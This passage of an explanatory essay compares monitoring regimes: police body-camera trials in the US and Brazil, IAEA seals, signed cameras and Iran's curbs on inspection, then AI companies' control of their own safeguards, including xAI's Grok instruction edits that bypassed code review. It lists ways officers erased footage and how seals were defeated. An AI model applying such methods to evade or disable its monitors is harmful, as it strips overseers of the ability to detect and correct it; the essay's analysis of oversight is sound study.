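| Activation | The officer, sometimes a control room | Nobody starts the camera, or its battery is flat |
| Storage | The police force or a contractor | The officer never uploads the video |
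| Deletion | The force's administrators | Someone erases the video, or its storage period runs out |
| Access | The police force | Investigators or defence lawyers cannot get the video |
| Policy | Police chiefs or the government | New rules require less recording or shorter storage |

Most of the research is about activation. According to *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a systematic review, researchers produced at least 30 evaluations of body cameras in six or seven years.

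### Ten trials and the recording rule

Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, analysed ten randomised trials with 2,122 officers in eight police departments. Week by week, the researchers randomly assigned a total of 4,915 shifts to "cameras on" or "cameras off". On camera shifts, officers had to start recording as soon as they got out of their vehicle to deal with someone, and tell that person about the recording. They could stop once the situation was stable or the suspect was in custody. The rule exempted a few kinds of case, such as serious sexual violence and dealings with informants. On the other shifts, officers were not supposed to wear cameras.

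On average, the cameras had no clear effect on the use of force, which the researchers measured as the number of reported incidents per arrest in which officers went beyond handcuffing. But force fell at some sites and rose at others. The researchers had planned to group the sites by whether officers followed the recording rule, which they judged from what the departments told them and from the cameras' data. They counted a "cameras off" shift as a breach if it had at least a minute of footage. They also counted a camera shift with no footage as a breach, since an officer was unlikely to go a whole shift without meeting anyone.

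| What officers did | Sites | Force on camera shifts compared with other shifts | Standardised difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rule on both kinds of shift | 3 | 37% lower | −0.346 (−0.614 to −0.077) |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, followed the rule on the others | 3 | 71% higher | 0.392 (0.136 to 0.647) |
| Used their discretion on both kinds of shift | 4 | No clear difference | 0.009 (−0.127 to 0.146) |
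| All sites | 10 | No clear difference | 0.021 (−0.089 to 0.130) |

A negative number in the last column means officers used less force on camera shifts, and an interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect. The result for the four sites where officers used their own discretion on both kinds of shift is unsurprising, because the shifts differed so little.

The 71 per cent increase is harder to explain. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers turned their cameras on when an encounter was already becoming violent. That would explain why the recordings contain a lot of force, but not why there was more force on camera shifts, which the researchers had picked at random. They also suggest that turning on a camera in the middle of an argument makes the suspect angrier, which could raise the total. The figures came from officers' own reports, so officers may also have reported more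 of the force they used when there might be a video of it.

### Why the trials do not settle the matter

The researchers randomised which shifts had cameras, but not whether officers obeyed the recording rule. Comparing shifts within a site is therefore a fair test of giving officers cameras under that department's conditions, but comparing groups of sites provides much weaker evidence. A department whose officers follow a recording rule probably differs in other ways from one whose officers ignore it. Its sergeants may be stricter, for example, and more likely to watch the footage and punish misconduct. If so, making officers in a lax department record everything might reduce force by much less than 37 per cent.

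The group that followed the rule was also small, with 160 of the 2,122 officers across three sites, two of which had only 23 and 22. The gap between the 37 per cent fall and the 71 per cent rise is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But with three sites in each group, it could easily reflect a difference between the sites other than officers' discretion.

A later trial in Washington, DC, makes the simple explanation less convincing. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomised officers instead of shifts, so nobody was supposed to alternate between working with and without a camera. They assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and none to the other 1,035. They estimated that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87, which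 is compatible with no effect. They also found no significant effect on complaints.

Washington's officers had to start recording when they received a call or began any action of their own. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others. On 98 per cent of days in 2016, there were at least as many videos as calls attended by camera-wearing officers, although two videos of one call could hide the lack of any video of another. Compliance was still evidently high, but officers' use of force did not fall.

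Bystanders' phones might already have had whatever effect a camera can have, so Yokum and colleagues checked incidents at night, when fewer people are filming. They found no effect from body cameras then either. They left the question of officers' discretion to future experiments. The two studies are compatible if a camera must be recording to restrain officers, but recording alone isn't enough. A camera can't do much to restrain officers who already use little unnecessary force or who don't expect anyone to act on the video.

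### Officers in Rio who left their cameras off

Compliance was much worse in Rocinha, a favela (an informal settlement) of about 120,000 people in Rio de Janeiro. *Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers* (Magaloni, Melo and Robles, 2023) describes an experiment that randomly assigned cameras to police shifts there from December 2015 to November 2016. It reports that 70 per cent of officers did not turn their cameras on. Officers did not record half of the incidents they registered, although the rules required them to, and the average camera ran for 1.4 minutes an hour.

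Officers who said in a survey that they had injured someone with a firearm on duty recorded less than their colleagues, while those who had faced more hostility from residents recorded more. This pattern is what one would expect if officers used their cameras to protect themselves, and one officer told the researchers that "nobody is obligated to generate proof against themselves". However, the survey had only about 250 responses and relied on officers' own accounts.

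Abuse probably goes unrecorded more often than incidents overall. If violent officers are more likely to leave their cameras off, a police force that records half of its incidents may record far fewer than half of its beatings.

Officers also avoided situations they would have had to record. On shifts with cameras, the odds that officers registered a stop-and-search or similar encounter fell by 39 per cent. Some residents may have welcomed this, since many had complained of slaps and rough searches. But officers also registered fewer responses to calls for help. The odds fell by 43 per cent for emergency calls and by 60 per cent for requests in the street. Officers may have handled some of the missing incidents without reporting them.

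Magaloni and colleagues tried to test discretion directly by telling some units to record their whole shift and others to record only encounters with the public. This was close to the experiment that the ten earlier trials lacked, but the researchers had to abandon the comparison in July 2016 because officers so disliked recording all the time. Officers could still switch their cameras off, and supervisors did little to stop them. About 80 per cent of officers knew they could be punished for not recording, but only 9 per cent had received a warning.

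### Continuous recording in São Paulo

The state of São Paulo stopped letting its officers decide when to record. Its Military Police, which reports to the state governor, patrols the streets and answers emergency calls, while a separate Civil Police investigates crimes. In 2019, police in the state killed 867 people, while police in the entire United States killed 1,116.

*Nota técnica sobre o uso de câmeras corporais*, by Bueno and Edler, describes how the programme began. In May 2019 state prosecutors sued the government over police killings and asked for cameras on officers' uniforms. That December, nine young people died in a crush after police moved in on a street party in the Paraisópolis neighbourhood. In July 2020 the governor, João Doria, announced the camera programme, Olho Vivo, and the first 500 cameras arrived the next month. The state later contracted for about 10,000.

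The cameras recorded officers' whole shifts, and officers could not switch them off. When they dealt with an incident, they had to press a button to add sound and improve the picture, so they kept some discretion. The police stored routine video for 60 days and incident video for a year. Supervisors had to review their officers' footage regularly.

The police introduced the cameras in stages, which let researchers compare precincts that had them with precincts that did not yet have them. Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Body-Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence*, estimate that the cameras reduced police killings by 0.200 per precinct every two months, or 51.8 per cent of the starting level of 0.386. An earlier estimate, in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do Body-worn Cameras Change Police Behavior in Brazil?*, was 57 per cent, or 104 deaths avoided in 14 months.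 Officers did not appear to avoid work as they had in Rocinha, since the number of incidents they reported rose by 12.6 per cent.

These results are stronger evidence for continuous recording than the comparison between groups of sites, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Killings are rare in any one precinct, and when Fagundes and colleagues counted them monthly instead of every two months, the estimated fall was only 36.4 per cent and no longer statistically significant by their preferred method. The police also gave cameras to more violent units first, and a unit that has just had an unusually bad year is likely to improve even without cameras. However, headquarters had fixed the list of units about eight months before the cameras arrived, and killings in those units were not already falling relative to the others.

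Bueno and Edler cite a study by the Brazilian Forum on Public Security and UNICEF, which found that killings by on-duty officers fell by 76.2 per cent between 2019 and 2022 in battalions with cameras and by 33.3 per cent in battalions without them. Other changes in that period may also have reduced killings. The pandemic kept people at home, and the police bought stun weapons and set up a commission to reduce risk. The São Paulo results also do not show the effect of continuous recording separately from that of the closer supervision that came with it.

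### A new government changes the rules

During the 2022 election campaign, Tarcísio de Freitas said the state should review the cameras, and he became governor in January 2023. According to Conectas' *UOL series exposes manipulation of Military Police body cam footage* (2024), his government cut that year's camera budget from 152 million reais to 97.6 million. Bueno and Edler calculate that the original budget would have paid for about 16,000 cameras, while the police had 10,125.

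In May 2024 the government approved a tender for cameras that would no longer record continuously. Magini (2025) reports in *A eficiência do uso de câmeras operacionais portáteis (COPs) pela Polícia Militar* that the officer or his department would start the recording. An earlier proposal for new cameras would have cut storage time from 60 days to 30 for routine video and from 365 days to 120 for incident video. Bueno and Edler objected that criminal investigations often take longer than that.

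An elected government changed the rules of its own monitor through a public tender, so the change was authorised and nobody had to break into a camera. The change gave the police back part of the control that the first design had removed. National law might have limited what a governor could change, but Ribeiro (2026) reports in *Congresso travou regulação de câmeras corporais enquanto letalidade policial batia recorde* that Brazil's Congress stalled regulation of the cameras while police killings reached a record.

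### Killings rose before the new cameras arrived

It is tempting to blame the new cameras for the rise in killings, but most of the rise came first.

| Period | Cameras | Police killings |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Continuous recording, programme expanding | Lowest number on record for on-duty military police |
| 2023 | Continuous recording, budget cut | First of three yearly increases |
| 2024 | Continuous recording, tender in May | 653 by on-duty military police |
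| 2025 | New cameras from about the middle of the year | 672 by on-duty military police |
| January to June 2026 | New cameras, 15,000 by May | 356 by all police, on and off duty, compared with 365 a year earlier |

Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* (2025) puts the increase in police killings between 2022 and 2024 at about 154 per cent. The old cameras, which recorded continuously, were still in use throughout that period, so cameras that officers could start themselves cannot have caused the increase. It also shows that continuous recording does not keep killings low by itself.

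Policing policy is a more likely cause. In July 2023, after someone murdered an officer in the coastal town of Guarujá, the government sent in special units in an operation that killed 28 people in 40 days. Another wave of operations, which ended in April 2024, killed 56 people by the official count. Bueno and Edler describe them as revenge operations. In the first three months of 2024, on-duty officers killed 72 people in five coastal towns, compared with 11 in the same months of 2023. Many officers in these operations had no cameras, although some local units did. A rule requiring continuous recording does not help if commanders send officers without cameras to do the most dangerous work.

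The operations explain only part of the increase, because the 72 deaths were about 11 per cent of the 653 killings by on-duty officers in 2024. Omega Research Foundation also points to weaker internal oversight and the governor's open doubts about the cameras. Because the governor is their most senior overseer, officers who hear these doubts may reasonably expect less trouble over what a camera records. The cameras would then deter officers less, even with no change to the devices, but this effect is difficult to measure.

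The evidence on the new cameras is mixed. Novo Momento's *Letalidade policial aumenta em SP em 2025*, a local news report based on prosecutors' figures, says that killings by on-duty officers rose by about 20 per cent, from 306 to 366, in the part of 2025 after the change, compared with the same period in 2024. Subtracting these figures from the yearly totals shows that killings in the earlier part of the year fell from 347 to 306. The shift from a fall to a rise coincided with the arrival of the new cameras, but killings were likely to fall in early 2025 anyway because the coastal operations had made early 2024 unusually deadly.

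In the first half of 2026, when the new cameras were much more widely used, police killings were slightly lower than a year earlier. The cameras may have contributed to the drop, but the figures are not enough to establish that. Killings remain high. Andrade (2026), in *Polícia de São Paulo mata uma pessoa a cada 12 horas*, puts the rate under the current governor at one person every 12 hours.

### The courts and the cameras in 2026

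The state's Public Defender's Office went to court to make officers wear cameras in operations like those on the coast. The president of the state court suspended an order requiring this, citing the cost, and the dispute reached Brazil's Supreme Court. In 2025 the state made an agreement there that covers the cameras, and it has reported figures on their use under that agreement.

According to Veja's *Relatório enviado ao STF mostra avanço na automação de câmeras corporais*, a new camera starts automatically when the control room assigns the officer to an incident or when another camera is nearby, and the control room can start it remotely. Otherwise, the officer must start it as soon as he safely can. The camera can recover scenes from before the recording began. This design leaves the officer less discretion than a simple on-off switch.

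The state told the court that 93.74 per cent of activations between August 2025 and June 2026 were automatic or remote. This percentage covers only the recordings that exist. If officers had 1,000 encounters and recorded 500 of them, 469 automatically, the figure would be about 94 per cent even though half of the encounters went unrecorded. A better measure would be the share of all encounters that were recorded, which requires an independent count of encounters.

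The gap is probably largest for stops that officers begin themselves, because no emergency call triggers the camera. Sampi's *Polícia de SP matou 13 pessoas por semana no 1º semestre* (2026) notes that remote activation depends on the officers involved reporting the incident. An officer who wants to avoid a recording can wait until the encounter is over to report it.

Officers also still find other ways to avoid capturing video. *Polícia Militar abre 50 procedimentos por mês por uso inadequado* (2026) reports 310 disciplinary cases over camera use between July and December 2025. They involved switching cameras off, not starting them, blocking lenses and letting batteries run down. Of the 61 cases that had ended, 28 led to reprimands and eight to confinement in barracks. That is a small number of cases for nearly 12,000 cameras in use, but civil police investigators said officers often claimed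 that a camera had been flat or off when they killed someone.

In June 2025, a lieutenant shot a homeless man, Jefferson de Souza Santos, who had already surrendered. The lieutenant said his camera's battery was flat, as was a third officer's. According to the prosecutor, the soldier with them tried to cover his own lens during the shooting. Recordings still contradicted the officers' claim that Santos had tried to take the soldier's gun. The lieutenant and the soldier are awaiting trial by jury. A second officer's camera is a useful backup if the first fails, but less so if the officers work together to avoid being recorded.

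Even a working camera may not deter an officer. In April 2026, a body camera recorded an officer telling his colleague that he was going to kill a man who was armed with a machete. Seconds later, the officer shot the man seven times. The man was standing still several metres away. The recording gave investigators evidence of what happened.

### Deleting the record

Continuous recording is no protection if someone can erase the result. In early 2024 Conectas summarised an investigation by the news site UOL, in which a military police officer described four ways to destroy footage from the old cameras:

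- Use the system's "remove" button.
- Keep the camera out of its docking station for 90 days, after which it erased the video automatically.
- Change the date of the recording, which affected when the system would delete it.
- For senior officers with administrative access, schedule the deletion when classifying the video.

This is one officer's account, and it doesn't show how often anyone used these methods. Two of them exploited automatic deletion, which is needed because storage is limited. If the deletion rule depends on a date that officers can edit, they can use it to tamper with the record. Conectas also pointed to the lack of an independent watchdog.

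The police can keep a video from being used without deleting it. According to Omega Research Foundation, the Military Police controls the system that manages the footage and has repeatedly prevented the Public Defender's Office from seeing it. A contractor stored the old cameras' video, but the police still decided who could watch it, so this gave outsiders little protection. Giving prosecutors and public defenders direct access to footage of every death would take that decision away from the force under investigation. A log that officers cannot edit could show who had viewed, reclassified or deleted each file.

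### The case for discretion

Police have good reasons not to record everything. A rape victim may not want to describe the attack on camera, and an informant could be in danger if a recording leaked. Officers need privacy during breaks. Batteries and storage also limit how long cameras can run. Officers in São Paulo say that recharging a new camera and uploading its video takes about 12 hours, which leads many of them to take their cameras out before they are fully charged.

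Privacy is the strongest of these reasons, but it supports specific exceptions more than letting officers choose in general. The ten trials specified in advance which cases were exempt. A force can also protect victims by restricting who sees a video, or by recording without sound until an incident begins, as São Paulo did at first. If an officer must stop recording, he can first say why on camera, and a supervisor can check the reason later. This resembles the rule that lets a train driver isolate faulty equipment only after reporting it.

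The cost argument is weaker. Bueno and Edler report that the camera contracts, which included storage and support, took up 0.7 per cent of the Military Police's spending commitments in 2022. Each camera cost about 9,500 reais a year. A force can deal with slow charging by buying spare cameras. This would add to the cost, but fewer officers would have a plausible excuse for a flat battery.

Continuous recording also makes tampering easier to notice, because a gap in the footage is a reason to investigate. When officers can choose whether to record, a supervisor cannot tell whether a video is missing because the officer forgot, thought the encounter was unimportant, or had something to hide.

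## Seals and cameras in nuclear inspection

The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states are diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The state is the monitored party, but it controls the building, the guards and the inspectors' entry. After an inspector installs a seal or camera and leaves, perhaps for months, people who work for the state have unsupervised access to the device.

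The agency also needs the state's consent to install the device there. According to *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), the agency's agreement with European states lets it seal a container only where both sides have agreed to this in their detailed arrangements. *Containment and Surveillance* also says that the equipment must run unattended for periods such as three months, and that inspectors must be able to recognise falsified data.

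No casing will keep out a government with that much time and privacy, so the agency relies on tamper evidence. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) reports that the agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. In 2021 the IAEA verified about 27,900 seals with a core group of about 275 inspectors, or roughly 100 seals per inspector.

### How the agency checks a seal

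The agency has used the same basic metal seal, about the size of a coin, since the 1960s. Wagman, in *Small device, big effect*, and Fournier describe how it works:

1. Before issuing a seal, staff record its number and the unique markings on its inner surfaces.
2. The inspector runs a wire around the item and snaps a copper cap onto the seal's base, which closes the loop.
3. On a later visit, the inspector looks for damage to the wire and the container, cuts the wire, takes the seal away and fits a new one.
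4. Staff in Vienna compare the markings with their record.

If someone has cut the wire and fitted a different seal, the markings inside it will not match those on record. A forger can't see the original markings without opening the seal. The numbered seal on *Tangmere*'s isolating cock failed at the first step of this check because nobody had written the number down.

The drawback is delay, since an inspector may carry the evidence of tampering home without knowing it. The agency has therefore developed an aluminium and polycarbonate seal that inspectors can check on the spot. They take three photographs of the seal when they fit it and compare these with new photographs when they return. Inspectors also use photographs to check the COBRA seal, which has a fibre-optic cable. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, and these cuts determine the pattern that light makes when shone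 through the cable.

These seals show that someone opened a container, but not when. An electronic seal sends pulses of light through a fibre-optic loop at short intervals, and if someone opens the loop, it stores the date, time and length of the opening in encrypted memory. According to Fournier, operators may attach and detach such seals themselves, and inspectors later compare the log with what the operators declared.

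Seals that log each opening partly answer the objection that seals delay repairs. An operator can open a store to mend a pump without waiting for an inspector, and an undeclared opening will appear in the log. The log doesn't record what the operator did while the store was open, so the agency links these seals to cameras.

### How a camera signs its pictures

The agency's cameras take still pictures at intervals of one second to ten minutes. The intervals are short in plants that enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. They can be longer in storage areas, because moving heavy material there requires setting up a crane.

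A state that wanted to hide a movement might try to substitute old pictures of an empty hall. To prevent this, the camera adds a digital signature to each picture, a number calculated from the picture and a secret key inside the camera. If someone changes even one pixel, the signature no longer matches, and they can't calculate a new one without the key. The signature also covers the time, so inspectors can detect an old picture passed off as new. The key and the image sensor are in a protected core with a mechanism that detects attempts to break in.

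A valid signature shows that the camera took the picture, but not that the scene was genuine. It also doesn't stop someone from turning off the lights, though the inspector would then find dark pictures and could ask why.

The inspected state has to trust the camera too. It may fear that a foreign device in a sensitive plant is spying, or that somebody will fake pictures to accuse it. The same worry would arise with the AI chip monitors that some researchers have modelled on this system. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, the camera's housing records details of any tampering so that both the agency and member states can trust the data.

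### Continuity of knowledge

Suppose inspectors measure the uranium in a container, seal it, point a camera at it and come back a year later. They can rely on the old measurement as long as the seal is intact and the camera stayed on and recorded nothing unusual. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

After a gap in seal or camera coverage, inspectors can measure the uranium again. If all of it is there, the gap may have done little harm. If some is missing, a new measurement can't show when it left or where it went.

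Gaps in camera coverage do more damage when inspectors are monitoring production. A workshop that can make ten centrifuge parts a day could make 1,000 while its cameras are off for 100 days. If the state declares 600 parts and shows inspectors all of them, recounting those parts will not reveal whether the workshop made up to 400 more. Inspectors can check records of raw material deliveries and electricity use, but most of those records also come from the state.

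Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, was more hopeful after a gap of this kind in Iran. He said in December 2021 that the agency had "ways to reconcile the facts on the ground" with Iran's account, according to DT Next's *IAEA showcases new surveillance cameras to be placed at Iran's nuclear site* (2021). Such methods could reduce the doubt in the example from 400 parts to perhaps 100, but they can't recover footage that was never recorded.

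### Johnston's tests of seals

An intact seal is good evidence only if it is hard to defeat without leaving a trace. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years testing whether seals could be defeated this way. Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) announced that he and three colleagues had defeated all 94 kinds of seal they had studied, from cheap adhesive tape to expensive optical and electronic devices, with 132 successful entries in total. Johnston and Garcia reported in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that most of the seals were in widespread use, including for critical applications.

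The team kept adding seals to its list. The summary of Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, mentions 198 "additional" seals, but that number probably includes the first 94, because the total was still only 244 after Johnston had moved to Argonne, another US government laboratory. The most expensive of the 244 cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. About 19 per cent, or roughly 46 seals, had a role in nuclear safeguards. The team's attack times are for a well-practised person working alone with low-tech methods, and a government could do much better.

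A seal that an expert can defeat may still deter a state, because a single mistake would expose the tampering. If technicians have a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection on each seal and have to open ten sealed containers, their chance of escaping every time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. But a team that has perfected its technique on spare seals may succeed every time, in which case opening ten containers is hardly riskier than opening one. The agency regularly uses COBRA seals together with metal ones and watches some seals with cameras, which helps more against such a team because the technicians have to defeat different devices at once.

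Some of the trouble comes from the seals' origin in domestic security. An article in Disarmament Diplomacy complained that the agency had often adopted American domestic seals, including the metal cap, with little or no modification. Staff at the US laboratories maintained that they had modified the seals first. A domestic seal protects an operator's store against a thief, who has to hurry, whereas in international inspection the operator is himself a suspect and can work on the seal for weeks.

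In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues recommended having people look for weaknesses as an attacker would, taking the threat from insiders more seriously, and keeping domestic and international safeguards distinct. In *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, Johnston (2006) wrote that every seal can be defeated and that makers and users greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. He thought the best choice of seal depends on the adversary, the staff's training and many other factors.

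His team also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, described in Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*. A conventional seal has to preserve the evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to remove it. An anti-evidence seal starts out holding secret information and erases it when someone opens the seal, so the intruder would have to restore information he never knew. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories have made a prototype seal whose material "bruises" when someone tampers with it. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, reports that the engineers were responding to the agency's worry that somebody might repair or counterfeit its seals.

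### Iran limits the monitoring, 2021 and 2022

Iran could keep the International Atomic Energy Agency from seeing its nuclear activities without defeating a seal. It had accepted extra inspections and monitoring under its 2015 nuclear deal with world powers. In early 2021, after the United States had left the deal and reimposed sanctions, Iran stopped the extra inspections. The cameras were to keep running for three months, according to IranWire, and Iran later agreed to extensions. But Iran kept the recordings and would release them only if the sanctions ended.

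This was a bypass. The cameras could be working perfectly, with a valid signature on every picture, and still give no warning because nobody at the agency could see the pictures.

That June, saboteurs attacked a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran removed the agency's cameras. It did not agree to replacements until December. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran style nuke monitoring camera* quotes an Iranian outlet as saying that Iran had first completed "judicial and security checks" on the damaged cameras, which suggests Iran suspected that they had been used to help the saboteurs.

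Western governments planned a resolution against Iran on the agency's 35-nation board in September 2021 but dropped it when Iran agreed to prolong some of the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. In June 2022 the board rebuked Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran had 27 cameras taken down. A monitored party that can shut off a monitor can use that power to bargain, and in this case Iran could also use it to retaliate against the overseer for a complaint.

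Ordinary inspections continued, so the agency still knew a good deal. It estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, while the 2015 deal had set a limit of 3.67 per cent. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons, by the agency's measure, if Iran enriched it further.

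### The strikes of June 2025 and after

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations over the undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the bombing. According to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*, Grossi later told the Security Council that the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety.

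Iran then passed a law that halted all cooperation beyond its basic treaty obligations until its nuclear facilities were assured of protection (IMNA, *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*). In September 2025, Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The IAEA (2025) said that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities by November. Another war began on 28 February 2026 and stopped the fieldwork again.

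| Period | What the agency could check in Iran |
|---|---|
| Until early 2021 | Declared sites, with the extra inspections and monitoring of the 2015 deal |
| Early 2021 to June 2022 | Declared sites, with some cameras whose recordings Iran kept |
| June 2022 to June 2025 | Declared sites, with 27 fewer cameras |
| Late 2025 | Many undamaged sites, none of the bombed ones |
| End of February to May 2026 | No sites |
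| June to November 2026 | The Bushehr power plant only |

In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the nuclear material at the bombed sites, including the highly enriched uranium. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of that uranium remains at one site. If inspectors found only that much, they would have to work out whether bombs had buried the rest or somebody had removed it, without seals or pictures to help them. The agency gets some information from satellites and has seen no sign of rebuilding at the bombed sites, but Grossi said that this was no substitute for access, according to RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

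For a few weeks, inspectors looked likely to return. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum in June on ending the war. South China Morning Post's *'War of words' won't stop Iran nuclear inspections, says IAEA* (2026) quotes Grossi on inspections, "This is going to happen." By November, inspectors still had access only to Bushehr.

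On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The formal ground was still the uranium traces at undeclared sites, but the resolution also recalled a June demand that Iran declare its remaining stocks. Russia and China voted against it, and both can veto any council action. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

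The board had last referred Iran in early 2006. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* reconstructs that episode and examines how officials use seals to infer a state's intentions. In 2026, Iran said it was keeping inspectors out, so officials did not need to infer this from a broken seal.

### Known to everyone, restored by no one

The agency's system still let governments know when Iran began to withhold recordings, when the cameras came down and how much uranium Iran had when the inspectors left. In the *Tangmere* case, by contrast, the signaller let the train carry on because he didn't know about the bypass. Seals and cameras may also be part of why Iran restricted monitoring openly instead of trying to deceive the agency, though this is hard to test. They can't reveal anything at a site the agency doesn't know about, and the agency has never inspected the new enrichment plant at Isfahan,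 which Iran declared just before the June 2025 war, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

But the agency has no police and can't force its way into a plant. It can only report to its board, which can refer a state to the Security Council, and then governments have to act. By the end of 2026, the Security Council had reimposed six resolutions with binding restrictions on Iran, as Iran Watch's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) records. Two countries had also bombed Iran's plants, destroying or badly damaging all three enrichment plants known to be working. The bombing left the agency unable to account for the uranium.

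Iran blames the loss on the attacks. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said Iran would not accept "being bombed on the one hand" while the agency demanded details of its materials and sites on the other, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. His argument has merit for June 2025, since inspectors had been able to verify the stock until then. It explains less well what followed, because the agency says it has been ready to return for months, and Iran has withheld access to undamaged sites as well as bombed ones.

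In November 2026 Grossi said that the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was, and that Iran would let inspectors back only as part of a wider political agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear programme, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

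## AI companies that can change their own safeguards

In nuclear inspection, the state controls the building but an outside agency runs the monitor. A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) usually controls both the system being monitored and the monitor. It trains the model, runs it on its own or rented computers, writes the software that checks the model's behaviour and decides how much risk is acceptable. Sometimes the company is also the monitored party, because some safeguards limit what it may build or sell.

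The company controls three layers of safeguards: standing instructions, monitoring software and a safety policy. The standing instructions, or system prompt, are text that the company puts before every conversation. The model processes them together with the user's message, so the company can use them to make a chatbot keep its answers short or refuse certain requests. The model usually follows these instructions, but not always. An employee can change them in minutes, whereas retraining a model takes far longer.

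Monitoring software runs alongside the model. For example, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, describes classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block those that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Other software watches agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, and alerts staff to suspicious actions.

The safety policy sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases a more capable model. The policy is a rule rather than a monitor, so employees have to run the tests and act on the results. But it fixes the point at which the company should stop, and the company can move that point, so it raises the same question as a monitor's settings.

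### Two changes to Grok that xAI called unauthorised

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X. In early 2025, Grok was naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. In February, someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions to shield the two men from this criticism. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI called the change unauthorised, blamed it on an employee who had come from OpenAI, and reversed it.

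At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's instructions again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. In a statement that VentureBeat printed, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that the new instructions required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also admitted that whoever made the change had circumvented its code review, in which someone else checks a change before it takes effect.

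xAI did not name the person or explain how the change got past the review. The story that a "rogue employee" was responsible came from Grok itself, which had no special knowledge of who had edited its instructions. An outsider also has only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised, and a company embarrassed by a change has a reason to describe it that way.

On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this may have been a side effect of the altered instructions, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream accounts in general. The evidence for that wording is weak because it comes from Grok's own description of its instructions.

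xAI announced three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and let the public comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) confirms the admission about code review and the promise of extra checks.

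The extra review is a form of separation of duty, and it should make it harder for one employee to make a secret change. But the company runs the review and employs the people who watch the answers. If its managers wanted to change Grok's politics, none of the three remedies would stop them, although publication might make the change easier to notice.

### The failure of July 2025

Two months later, Grok failed more badly after a change xAI made itself. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that handles material before Grok writes a reply, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The next day, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that old code in the update had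 made Grok susceptible to posts it read on X, including extremist ones.

| | February 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Instructions | Instructions | Code that handles material before Grok replies |
| Who was responsible, according to xAI | A former OpenAI employee | An unnamed person who circumvented code review | xAI, in its own update |
| Effect on Grok | Less criticism of Musk and Trump | "White genocide" in unrelated replies | Praise for Hitler |

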